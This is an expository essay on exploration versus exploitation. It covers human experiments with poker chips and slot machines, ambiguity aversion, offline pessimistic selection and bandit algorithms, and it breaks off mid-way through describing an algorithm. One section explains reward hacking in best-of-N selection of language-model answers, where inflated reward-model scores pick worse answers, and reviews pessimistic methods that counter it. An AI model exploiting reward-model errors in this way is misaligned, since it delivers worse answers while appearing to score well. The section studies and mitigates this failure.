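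An overestimate can last as long as an underestimate if bad results go unseen. Suppose B succeeds half the time but half of its failures are never recorded. Its recorded success rate will settle at about 67 per cent, so a decision-maker who knows that A succeeds 60 per cent of the time will stay with B. Further trials will only increase their confidence in the wrong figure. The hiring study has a similar weakness, because it counts an applicant as good if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the managers who make the offers underrate a group, interviewing more of its members won't reveal the mistake.

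A result can also be visible but misleading. A company might try out a new supplier only on easy jobs, where any supplier's success rate is 15 percentage points higher than on ordinary jobs. A new supplier that would succeed on 50 per cent of ordinary jobs would then succeed on 65 per cent of the easy ones, and would keep looking better than an established supplier that succeeds on 60 per cent of ordinary jobs. More easy jobs wouldn't correct the overestimate, but giving both suppliers the same mix of work would.

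## Whether people value what they could learn

People who prefer familiar options may have considered what they could learn from an unfamiliar one and found it too little, or they may never have thought about it. An experimenter can tell which by changing only how useful the information would be. As the information becomes more useful, people who weigh it should choose the less familiar option more often, while people who ignore it should choose as before.

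### Two bags of poker chips

*Shunning uncertainty* (Trautmann and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports a first experiment in which 99 students in the Netherlands chose between two bags. One held five red and five black chips. The other held ten chips that the student had taken blindfolded from a box of 50 red and 50 black, so its mix was unknown. The student named a color, drew a chip from the chosen bag and won €10 if the color matched. For a single bet, both bags give an even chance of winning, but only 23 per cent of students picked the unknown bag.

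Other students bet twice on the same bag, putting the chip back after the first draw, and could name a different color the second time. The known bag was then worth €10 in total. The unknown bag was worth more because the first chip gave a clue to the mix. The second draw has a one-in-ten chance of producing the same chip. Otherwise it produces a different chip, which matches the first one's color 49 times in 99. Naming the color just drawn therefore wins the second bet 1/10 + 9/10 × 49/99 = 54.5 per cent of the time, which makes the unknown bag worth €10.45. When each bag held only four chips, one chip revealed more about the mix, and the unknown bag was worth €11.20.

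In a second experiment, 47 students had to draw one chip from each bag as a clue before making a single bet. In a fourth experiment, 32 students chose between a bag with one red and one black marble and a bag whose two marbles were either both red or both black. One draw from the bag with matching marbles reveals their color, so the second bet is certain to win. The same students then did the four-chip task.

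| Task | Known bag | Unknown bag | Chose unknown bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | €5.00 | €5.00 | 23% |
| Two bets, ten chips | €10.00 | €10.45 | 39% |
| Two bets, four chips | €10.00 | €11.20 | 29% |
| One bet after a forced sample | €5.00 | €5.45 | 36% |
| Two bets, one draw settles the color | €5.00 | €7.50 | 75% |
| Two bets, four chips, straight afterwards | €10.00 | €11.20 | 31% |

A student who dislikes uncertainty might reasonably give up 45 cents to avoid it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser added the four-chip task to test this explanation, because the information is almost three times as valuable in that task. The share of students choosing the unknown bag fell instead of rising, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One weakness of the test is that students have to notice that one chip gives more information about a bag of four than about a bag of ten.

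The fourth experiment shows that most students could see the value of information when a single draw revealed everything about a bag's contents. But 15 of the 24 who had chosen the uniform bag went back to the known bag in the next task. Trautmann and Zeckhauser conclude that these students failed to apply the principle to the new task. However, the gain had also fallen, from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. A student who understood both tasks but wanted an extra 20 per cent for facing an unknown bag would have made the same two choices. Given how the students used the clues they received, it seems more likely that most of the 15 neglected the value of information.

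### What the students got wrong

A color drawn from an unknown bag is more likely to come up again, but nine of the 23 students who bet twice on such a bag in the first experiment bet against the color just drawn. Four of them, whom Trautmann and Zeckhauser call fallacious switchers, had guessed correctly and then switched colors. The other five, the insensitive stickers, had guessed wrongly and kept their color. Both patterns fit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a color is less likely to come up when it has just done so.

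These mistakes remove most of the benefit. In the ten-chip task, 8 of the 13 students with the unknown bag made the right second bet. At that rate, the bag is worth about €10.10 rather than €10.45, so a student who expected to misread the clue had little reason to choose the unknown bag.

The forced sample revealed two milder errors. Of the 47 students, 35 correctly said that the color they had drawn was probably in the majority, but 23 of these still bet on the known bag. Some underestimated the size of the effect, explaining that one chip was weak evidence. Others, whom Trautmann and Zeckhauser call minimum learners, counted only the chips they could be sure of. After drawing a red chip, they were certain of one red chip in the unknown bag and five in the known bag, so they preferred the known bag.

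In the third experiment, 43 students put a price on information. They could bet on an unknown four-chip bag for €20, or see one chip first and bet for a smaller prize. The sample raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 62 per cent, so a student who cares only about the average payoff should accept any prize above €16.20. The lowest prize the students would accept averaged €14.08, so they overpaid for the sample. Fifteen of them named prizes below €14, averaging €9.07, though even a sample that guaranteed a win would only justify accepting €10. Eight of these fifteen then planned bets that ignored or contradicted the sample.

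Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that the pricing procedure may have confused people. Still, these students seem to have overlooked information when it came as a by-product of choosing a bag, and misjudged its value when someone pointed it out, so it is hard to conclude that they thought it worthless.

Some of the reluctance to choose the unknown bag had nothing to do with learning. In another test, students named one color for two draws and won only if both draws were that color. The chance of winning is 25 per cent with the known bag and 27.2 per cent with the unknown bag, which may have a lopsided mix that makes two draws of the same color more likely. Only 12 of 32 students chose the unknown bag.

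### The Horizon Task

Another experiment suggests that people do explore more when they will have time to use what they learn. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had 31 students play 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points, varying around a fixed average that differed between the machines. The students knew at the start of each game whether they would have one free choice or six.

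In an ordinary bandit problem, people mostly choose options that have paid well, so the less familiar option usually also looks worse. The Horizon Task avoids this problem by fixing the first four plays. In some games, the student had to play one machine once and the other three times, whatever they paid. Wilson and colleagues then looked only at the first free choice, when the student had the same kind of information in long and short games.

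They described that choice with a simple model, which gives the chance of picking the less familiar machine as

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(D + A) / (√2·σ)]),

leaving out a small preference for the left or right side. D is the less familiar machine's average so far minus the other machine's. A is an exploration bonus, measured in points, and σ measures how erratic the choices are. When D = −A, the student is equally likely to choose either machine.

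With six choices left, students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. This bonus was larger than with one choice left, an increase seen in 25 of the 30 students in the analysis. It was somewhat larger than the optimal bonus, so these students, if anything, overvalued the information. Their choices also became more erratic, which leads to some exploration by chance. Wilson and colleagues call the increase in the bonus directed exploration and the more erratic choices random exploration.

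*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same two increases in 46 people, though it comes from Wilson's own group. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* found a similar effect in a different task, where young people picked either one apple or six. Those with six picks chose less familiar options more often, even when those options had a lower expected value. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links behavior in the Horizon Task to how much people value later rewards, as expected if they weigh the future use of information.

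The measure of erratic choice is harder to interpret, because a student who responds consistently to something the model leaves out, such as the order of the payoffs, will look erratic. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* examines this problem, which is less of a threat to the finding about the bonus. It is also unclear how much these tasks reveal about behavior outside the laboratory. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found that people's exploration could be measured across several bandit tasks but had no link to their scores on personality and psychiatric questionnaires.

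### How both results can hold

The two experiments measure different things. In the Horizon Task, the difference between the machines' averages varies from game to game, so even a small change in the bonus shifts the measured point of indifference. The bags offer only one comparison. If a student dislikes the unknown bag as much as losing €1, a learning benefit of 45 cents will offset only part of that dislike and leave the choice unchanged. The share choosing the unknown ten-chip or four-chip bag was 34 per cent with two bets and 23 per cent with one. This difference is in the direction expected from the Horizon Task, but samples this small can easily produce such a gap by chance.

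*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that comparing long games with short ones also removes the effect of a person's general attitude to unknown odds. The Horizon Task is therefore a good test of whether people respond to the horizon, but it can't show whether their general dislike of the unknown is reasonable.

The information is easier to use with slot machines, too. A student can keep playing a machine that pays well and leave a bad one for the remaining rounds. With the bags, the student has to stay with the chosen bag and work out which color the first draw favors, and the gambler's fallacy leads them to expect the wrong one. The Horizon Task also gives people hundreds of games to develop a rule of thumb, such as trying the less familiar machine first when the game is long.

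A rule of this kind would explain why people explored too much in one setting and too little in the other. On this reading, they notice that information is useful when the situation resembles ones they know, but they don't calculate its value. Their preference for the familiar option is therefore poor evidence that they had little to learn from the unfamiliar one.

### The defence from ambiguity aversion

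When choices repeat, an unknown option can be worth trying even if it is less likely to succeed the first time, though someone with ambiguity aversion might still consider caution reasonable. Trautmann and Zeckhauser describe a known option that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and an unknown one that is equally likely to have a success rate of 90 per cent or 20 per cent. For a single choice, the known option is better, with a 60 per cent chance of success against 55 per cent. With two choices, trying the unknown option first and switching to the known one if it fails gives an average of 1.245 successes, compared with 1.2 from choosing the known option twice.

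Now suppose the person won't commit to even odds and thinks the chance that the unknown option is the good kind could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. In a common model of ambiguity aversion, called multiple priors, the person judges each plan by its worst expected result over this range. The worst case is 0.3, where trying the unknown option gives only 1.035 expected successes in two rounds. An ambiguity-averse person would choose the known option both times, but with five rounds they would try the unknown option first. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of exploring but doesn't remove it unless the person thinks the chance of a good option could be zero.

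Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, proves that a version of the Gittins index still gives the best policy for an ambiguity-averse person. The incentive to try an option falls as that option becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other options become more ambiguous. Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse people have lower indices, so they appear to undervalue what they could learn by trying an option. Yet they would pay more than others to be told its average quality. Someone who values information highly may therefore still be reluctant to experiment because they dislike the uncertainty during the trial.

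This defence doesn't fit the bag experiments well. The students knew that the box was half red, so they could in principle have calculated the odds of every mix. Worst-case reasoning doesn't clearly favor the known bag either. A student who names red first, and then repeats whatever color comes up, can expect only 0.88 wins from a bag with two red chips in ten, compared with 1 from the known bag. But if the student tosses a coin to choose the first color, the first bet has an even chance of winning whatever the bag contains. If a fraction x of the chips are red, the second bet wins with probability x² + (1−x)², which is never below one half. The unknown bag is then at least as good as the known one for every mix, and better unless the colors are exactly balanced.

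An ambiguity-averse student could reply that once the coin has landed, they are again betting on a particular color from an unknown bag, and they dislike that bet as much as before. The coin-flip argument works only for someone who judges the whole plan in advance and then sticks to it.

### Refusing free information

The same tension can make an ambiguity-averse person turn down free information, in which case Good's theorem fails. Suppose someone can take €4 or bet on a fair coin, which pays €10 for heads. The bet is worth €5, so they prefer it. A friend has seen the coin land and has drawn a chip from a bag of red and black chips. The person thinks the chance of red could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The friend offers to say whether the coin and chip match, meaning heads with red or tails with black.

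If the friend reports a match, heads is exactly as likely as red, and if the friend reports no match, it is as likely as black. Either way, the chance of heads has gone from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. In the worst case the bet is now worth only €1, so the person will take the €4 whatever the friend says. Knowing this beforehand, they would pay up to €1 to avoid hearing the report.

The person could still ignore the report and bet, as Good's proof requires, but expects not to want to. After a match they worry that red is unlikely, and after no match they worry that it is likely, but the two worries can't both be right. The friend's report can't harm someone who has a single probability of red, whatever it is.

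Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat this kind of behavior as a reason to doubt that ambiguity aversion is rational. They suggest that people who avoid unknown odds are applying a rule of thumb that works in other situations, such as when the other side of a bet may know more. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, are more sympathetic to people who lack precise probabilities. They accept that Good's theorem fails for such people under plausible decision rules, but they prefer rules that permit people to refuse free evidence over rules that require them to refuse it.

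Another reply is to choose the bet in advance and keep to it whatever the friend says, so that the report can do no harm. But this means having to act later on a plan that no longer looks best. None of this explains much about Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students, who were willing to pay too much for a sample when someone offered them one.

### Language models and people

Researchers have begun to give similar tasks to large language models. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with people on two bandit problems. One had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so an option left untried for a while became uncertain again.

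Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice model with a bonus for uncertainty, much like the one in the Horizon Task. With two options, language models that wrote out their reasoning before answering had larger bonuses than those that answered at once, and some matched or exceeded the human level. With four changing options, reasoning usually raised the bonus but left it well below the human level. The bonus stayed negative for the basic Google and DeepSeek models, so these models tended to avoid uncertain options even when prompted to reason. The language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

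In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated how players collect evidence from how they interpret it. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time, and the others showed red half the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then guessed which button was different. Only the guess counted, so pressing a button was useful only for what it revealed.

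The 46 people who finished guessed correctly about 61 per cent of the time, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best possible strategy scores 67.8 per cent. To find out where players lost points, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have guessed correctly from the evidence each player had gathered. Several models interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to gather. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor interpretation by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. The students with the poker chips often chose evidence poorly and misinterpreted it too.

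In this task, however, the most informative button is always the available one that currently seems most likely to be the odd one out. Good sampling therefore means checking that button again, and a model that kept trying unfamiliar buttons would have done worse.

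## Pessimistic selection when no more data will come

An offline choice is made from a fixed set of past data and can't be revised later. A health service faces one when it has to use old patient records to pick a treatment that it will then use for years. Because no later decision can benefit from what is learned, the exploration bonus should be zero. Much of the research on offline choice goes further and recommends a penalty for options with few records.

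The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule applies such a penalty. It subtracts a margin from each option's average and picks the option with the highest score. With the margin that UCB1 adds, √(2 ln t / n), option A scores 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28 and option B scores 0.70 − 0.96 = −0.26, so the rule picks A. Like UCB1's scores, these are for ranking the options and are not estimates. A narrower margin would also favor A, as long as it exceeds about 1.1 standard errors.

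### Why the highest average fails

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example where the obvious rule of picking the option with the highest raw average fails badly. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, for an average of 1/4. Suppose there are 500 records, 490 of the sure option and one each of ten others. The chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 on its single trial is 94 per cent. In that case, the decision-maker picks an option with a recorded average of 1 and loses 1/4 on average in every future use. If the decision-maker could keep learning from new results, a few more trials would expose the mistake.

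More records of the sure option wouldn't help, because its average is already exactly right. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss can come close to 0.3 even when the best option accounts for more than 90 per cent of a large dataset.

Their version of the LCB rule uses a margin of √(ln(2kN) / 2n), where k is the number of options and N the total number of records. In the example, the margin is about 0.10 for the sure option and 2.16 for each of the others. The sure option scores 0.40 and a lucky alternative scores −1.16, so the rule correctly chooses the sure option.

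Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate the loss into parts, which makes it clear what the penalty removes. (RL is reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good decisions from rewards. In its offline form, the learner has only past data.) For a single choice, the loss compared with the best option is the sum of three terms:

- **Spurious correlation:** the chosen option's estimate minus its true value.
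- **Intrinsic uncertainty:** the best option's true value minus its estimate.
- **Optimization error:** the best option's estimate minus the chosen option's estimate.

Suppose A's true rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.50, and the decision-maker picks B for its average of 0.70. The terms are 0.20, 0 and −0.10, which sum to the actual loss of 0.10.

With unbiased estimates, intrinsic uncertainty averages to zero, because which option is best doesn't depend on the data. Optimization error is never positive for someone who picks the highest estimate. So the harm comes from spurious correlation, which is another name for the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues point out that this term can be large if just one option has only a single record. The problem gets worse when decisions come in sequence, as in a course of treatment, because the data then have to cover every situation that might arise.

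Subtracting a wide enough margin makes it very likely that no option's score is above its true value. When that holds, spurious correlation cannot add to the loss. Only uncertainty about the best option itself remains, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can eliminate it.

### What the LCB rule guarantees

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose every option's true value lies within its margin of its average. Let c be the option that the LCB rule picks and j any other option. Then

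true value of c ≥ average of c − margin of c ≥ average of j − margin of j ≥ true value of j − 2 × margin of j.

The chosen option is therefore worse than any option j by at most twice j's margin. If the data cover some good option well, its margin is small, and the LCB rule does nearly as well as that option or better, even if there is little data on the rest. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for any option the data cover, whether or not it is the best one. They extend the approach to policies, which pick an option according to the situation, such as the type of patient.

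By the same steps, someone who picks the option with the highest upper bound loses at most twice the margin of the option they *chose*. This limit is useful when the choice is repeated, because each trial of the chosen option shrinks its margin. In an offline choice the margin doesn't shrink, and the rule tends to pick an option with a wide margin.

Picking the option with the most records and ignoring the results is cruder but can do even better. If the best option supplies 80 per cent of the data on average, a formula from Rashidinejad and colleagues puts the expected loss with 100 records at no more than about two ten-billionths. The LCB bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. But the cruder rule relies entirely on the judgment of whoever made the earlier choices, and it can fail completely if they chose the best option less than half the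 time.

Whether it makes sense to prefer the more familiar option depends on why it has more records. A's 90 of the 100 trials are evidence for A if earlier buyers had good reasons to prefer it, but not if A simply came on the market first. The LCB rule picks the option with the highest average when the margin is zero, and moves towards the option with the most records as the margin widens. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single margin is best for both kinds of data when the choice is between fixed options. When there are several types of case, such as different kinds of patient, they find that the LCB rule achieves the best possible rate for both, up to logarithmic factors.

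### Optimism does as well in the worst case

These results seem to make pessimism the offline counterpart of UCB. But Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that the usual argument for it is incomplete. They study rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average + α/√n.

A negative α gives an LCB rule, a positive α gives a UCB rule, and zero gives the greedy rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has an expected loss of at least a constant divided by √m on some problem, where m is the number of records for the option with the fewest records. They also prove that every α within a certain range, from pessimistic to optimistic, keeps the worst-case expected loss within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound. All three kinds of rule are therefore minimax optimal up to that factor.

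A and B show why the rules tie. With UCB1's wide margins, the LCB rule would pick A even if B had succeeded in all ten trials, because B would score only 0.04. The UCB rule would pick B even if B had failed all ten, because B would score 0.96 to A's 0.92. If A's true rate is 0.60, picking A under the LCB rule loses 0.30 when B's true rate is 0.90, and picking B under the UCB rule loses 0.30 when B's is 0.30. The worst case for either rule comes from the less familiar option, and the data can't show which case applies.

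The theorem is about how fast the worst loss shrinks as data accumulate, and its bound is loose. With two options and 10,000 records of each, the bound is still about 0.21. With as little data as there is for B, the bound is too loose to be informative.

A finer standard might separate the rules, such as doing as well as possible on every individual problem. In repeated choice, Lai and Robbins found a rule that meets this standard in the long run. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can meet it, even to within a constant factor. For any offline rule, there are problems where another reasonable rule's loss is smaller by as large a factor as one likes. This is because a rule that favours one option does very well when that option is better and badly when it isn't, and no new data arrive to correct it.

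Pessimism can still be the better choice when there are many options. The LCB rule does well if at least one good option is well known, while the UCB rule does well only if all the options worse than some good one are well known, which is a stricter condition. Suppose five of ten options, picked at random, have long records and the others have one record each. The best of the five well-known options ranks about second out of ten on average, while an option picked at random from the rest ranks in the middle. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, LCB then has the better guarantee in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. With two options, the formula gives 50 per cent, and in their simulations each rule was best about half the time. The formula assumes that how well an option is known is unrelated to how good it is.

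Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favors the LCB rule. They divide each problem's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data when told which option is best. On this measure, the LCB rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the UCB and greedy rules can do arbitrarily worse. A given loss therefore counts for more when the data cover the best option well. Anyone who adopts the criterion accepts that missing a good option matters little if the data barely cover it, which is the mistake that pessimism makes. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps.

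### What a single choice justifies

Someone who trusts their prior and isn't averse to risk doesn't need any of these bounds. Their best single choice is the option with the highest posterior mean, since that is its expected payoff. Ranking by posterior mean already removes the optimizer's curse, and deducting more for uncertainty can lower the expected payoff of the choice but can't raise it.

Shrinkage and pessimism often favor the same option, because both lower the estimate of an option that looks good on little evidence. But shrinkage raises estimates below the typical value, whereas pessimism lowers every estimate. The table uses the Beta(10,10) prior and UCB1's margin. Each pair of figures lists the better-known option first.

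| Records | Posterior means | Lower bounds | Posterior mean favors | LCB favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 90, 7 of 10 | 0.582, 0.567 | 0.28, −0.26 | Better-known | Better-known |
| 54 of 90, 9 of 10 | 0.582, 0.633 | 0.28, −0.06 | Less-known | Better-known |
| 36 of 90, 4 of 10 | 0.418, 0.467 | 0.08, −0.56 | Less-known | Better-known |

In the last two rows, choosing by the LCB rule loses about 0.05 successes per use on average. A less pessimistic rule can lead to the same choice. In the second row, there is a 5 per cent chance that the better-known option's rate is below 0.50, and the same chance that the other's is below 0.49, so ranking by these lower limits still favors the better-known option. The optimizer's curse alone does not justify preferring that option.

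One such reason is distrust of the prior. Suppose the decision-maker keeps the prior's weight at 20 imaginary trials but thinks the typical success rate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The posterior mean for 54 of 90 then lies between 0.55 and 0.62, and for 9 of 10 it lies between 0.50 and 0.77. The prior has two thirds of the weight in the less-known option's estimate and less than a fifth in the other's, so doubts about it matter more for the less-known option. The better-known option is better in the worst case but worse in the best case, so distrust alone doesn't settle the choice. The decision-maker must also have a reason to give the worst case special weight, as people with ambiguity aversion do. Someone willing to assign probabilities to the different priors would combine them into a single prior and go back to comparing posterior means.

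Risk aversion is another possible reason for pessimistic selection, though it has no effect on a single trial that either succeeds or fails. The posterior mean is then the chance of success, and everyone who prefers success to failure should choose the option with the highest one. Risk aversion matters when one choice affects many outcomes. If a hospital will give the chosen drug to thousands of patients, an error in the estimated rate affects all of them together. By a normal approximation, the option with 54 successes in 90 trials has a 4 per cent chance of a true rate below one half, and the option with 9 in 10 has a 6 per cent chance. A hospital whose priority was to avoid a rate below one half could reasonably choose the first, although the second would cure more patients on average.

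The decision-maker may also have a duty not to do worse than current practice. A doctor might owe patients a treatment at least as good as the usual one, and so switch only when the lower bound on the new treatment's benefit is above the usual one's expected benefit. This duty favors whichever treatment is already in use. That is usually the more familiar one, but a clinic that had recently adopted a little-known drug would have the same reason to keep it.

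### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers of language models use a form of offline choice called best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to the same question, and a reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, scores each one. The system then returns the highest-scoring answer without a chance to check it first. The reward model is usually accurate on typical answers and less so on strange ones, which are like options with very few records.

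A larger N makes it more likely that there is a good answer among the candidates, but also that there is a bad answer with an inflated score. Past some point, the returned answers get worse as their scores keep rising, a failure known as reward hacking. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from best-of-N is at most about

C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is larger when the language model rarely produces the good answers one hopes to find, and ε is the reward model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) on the language model's answers.

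The loss can grow as ε√N because a reward model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a rare answer. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the language model gives a certain answer once in a hundred tries. If the reward model scores this answer 0.5 too high and all the others correctly, its mean squared error is still only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is ε². The answer will rarely appear if the language model generates one candidate, but with a hundred candidates there is a 63 per cent chance that it appears at least once, and it may well be selected because of its inflated score. In general, an answer that turns up once in N tries can have an error of ε√N without raising the mean squared error above ε². Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow at this rate.

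Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count. It picks an answer at random, and each answer's probability is the language model's probability of giving it, times a factor that rises with the score. The factor has a ceiling, so an answer the model rarely gives stays unlikely however high its score. The developer sets the ceiling separately from N, and once N is large enough, the guarantee no longer gets worse as N grows. With the ceiling set well, the loss is at most about ε√C, the best that any method can guarantee. Best-of-N can't match this in general, even with the ideal N. For example, if ε is 0.05 and C is 4, the guaranteed limit on the loss is roughly 0.10 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.22 for Best-of-N, again ignoring constants.

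Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidate answers per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers, with margins of error of about 1 point.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
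| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best setting for the pessimistic method but made best-of-N use all 8,192 candidates. They report that many of the differences across their tests are not statistically significant, and suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal.

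In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their method is closer to the LCB rule and subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the size of the error sets the penalty. Researchers had already used the same kind of error as an exploration bonus to draw a learner towards unfamiliar situations, and Yu and colleagues reverse its sign to make it a penalty.

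They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, so the other two tasks, harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning problems, were unfamiliar to it.

| Task | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
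| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large N on two of the three tasks. On the two unfamiliar tasks, it worked best alone, with the system returning the most typical-looking answer, because adding the reward model's scores made the results worse. But the penalty may measure more than uncertainty. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Typical answers followed the required format, so some of the gain may come from preferring answers that follow instructions. Following instructions would itself be a sign of quality, and a reward model trained to detect it might not need the penalty.

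Preferring the most common option can also fail. Majority voting, which returns a language model's most frequent answer, resembles picking the option with the most records, and it fails when that answer is wrong. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) constructs cases where majority voting still loses a fixed amount however many answers the model writes. Best-of-N fails the same way in other cases.

How best-of-N compares with pessimistic selection also depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge an answer by how often it would beat one of the model's ordinary answers, rather than by its average quality. Developers often evaluate open-ended writing this way because nobody can observe its true quality as a number. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' pessimistic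 method can do far worse than a simpler variant that Sriraman and Block propose. Block worked on all three papers cited here that analyze pessimistic selection, so this revision comes from one of its proponents. Best-of-N is still prone to reward hacking when N is too large, and their variant prevents this by limiting how far the selection can depart from the model's ordinary answers.

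## How the horizon decides between optimism and pessimism

Optimism and pessimism favor different options when choosing between A and B, but a Bayesian decision-maker can use both. It first corrects each option's estimate by shrinkage, then adds an exploration bonus equal to the value of a trial for later choices. Only the bonus depends on the horizon, and it is zero at the last choice.

The bonus can change the decision even when the horizon is short. Suppose the decision-maker knows A's rate to be exactly 0.582 and has the usual Beta(10,10) prior for B. Working backwards from the last round shows that the best plan is to choose A every time with five rounds or fewer, and to try B first with six or more. B's shrunken estimate is 0.567, so its first trial yields 0.015 fewer successes on average than a trial of A. With six rounds, the chance to stay with B after good results adds 0.018 successes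 on average, slightly more than the first trial loses.

Someone without a prior can't do this calculation, so they have to choose whether to add a margin to each option's average, as UCB does, or subtract it, as LCB does.

### Past data followed by further choices

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a decision-maker who starts with a fixed set of past records and then makes T further choices, seeing the result of each. When T = 1, this is an offline choice. As T grows, the past records matter less and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem.

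They measure regret in the usual way, against the best option, and also against past practice, which means continuing to choose each option as often as it appears in the records. In the records for A and B, A was chosen 90 per cent of the time, so if the true rates are 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, past practice averages 0.605. A hundred choices of A then have a regret of 5 against the best option and 0.5 against past practice. For a hundred choices of B, the figures are 0 and −4.5.

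The table gives the worst case for each rule, leaving out constants and logarithms. K is the number of options, m is the total number of past records, and m_min is the number of records for the option with the fewest. S is the sum of the square roots of the options' record counts. The figures are for A and B, where m_min is 10 and S is 12.6.

| Further choices | Regret against | UCB | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
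| T = 1 | Best option | 1/√m_min = 0.32 | 1/√m_min = 0.32 |
| T = 1 | Past practice | 1/√m_min = 0.32 | S/m = 0.13 |
| T = m = 100 | Best option | √(Km) = 14 | m/√m_min = 32 |
| T = m = 100 | Past practice | √(Km) = 14 | S = 13 |
| T = 10,000 | Best option | √(KT) = 141 | T/√m_min = 3,162 |
| T = 10,000 | Past practice | √(KT) = 141 | T·S/m = 1,265 |

(The figures against past practice are upper limits, and some may be too high.)

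For a single choice, the two rules do equally well when measured against the best option, as Xiao and colleagues had already found. LCB does better only when the rules are compared with past practice. That standard is reasonable for a company that must not do worse than its current system, but it favors the familiar option by construction. This result gives no reason to prefer LCB to someone who only wants the best result from one choice.

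Over long horizons, UCB is better on both measures. LCB's regret grows in proportion to T because nothing in the rule makes it return to an option with a low score. In the worst case that Sentenac and colleagues construct, the best option has the fewest records and looks poor in them, and LCB never picks it.

How evenly the records are spread across the options matters as much as how many there are. If every option has the same number of records, every margin is the same width, so UCB and LCB make the same first choice and UCB does better from then on. Uneven records give LCB its advantage. If all the records come from one option, the two rates for regret against past practice are not equal until T is about K times m. With 20 options and 2,000 records, that is 40,000 further choices.

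### A budget for exploring

Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm called OTO ("offline to online") that keeps a budget for exploration. It makes the UCB choice when the budget is positive and the LCB choice otherwise.

The budget depends on β, α and a baseline. The term β measures how uncertain the value of past practice is, and equals (S/m)·√(2 ln(K/δ)), where δ is a small allowance for error in the confidence bounds. The user chooses α. The baseline is the highest initial lower bound minus αβ. In each round, OTO then does the following.

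1. It finds the option that UCB would pick and the option that LCB would pick.
2. For the proposed UCB choice, and for every UCB choice it has already made, it takes that option's current lower bound and subtracts the baseline. Little-known options have low lower bounds, so these amounts are usually negative at first.
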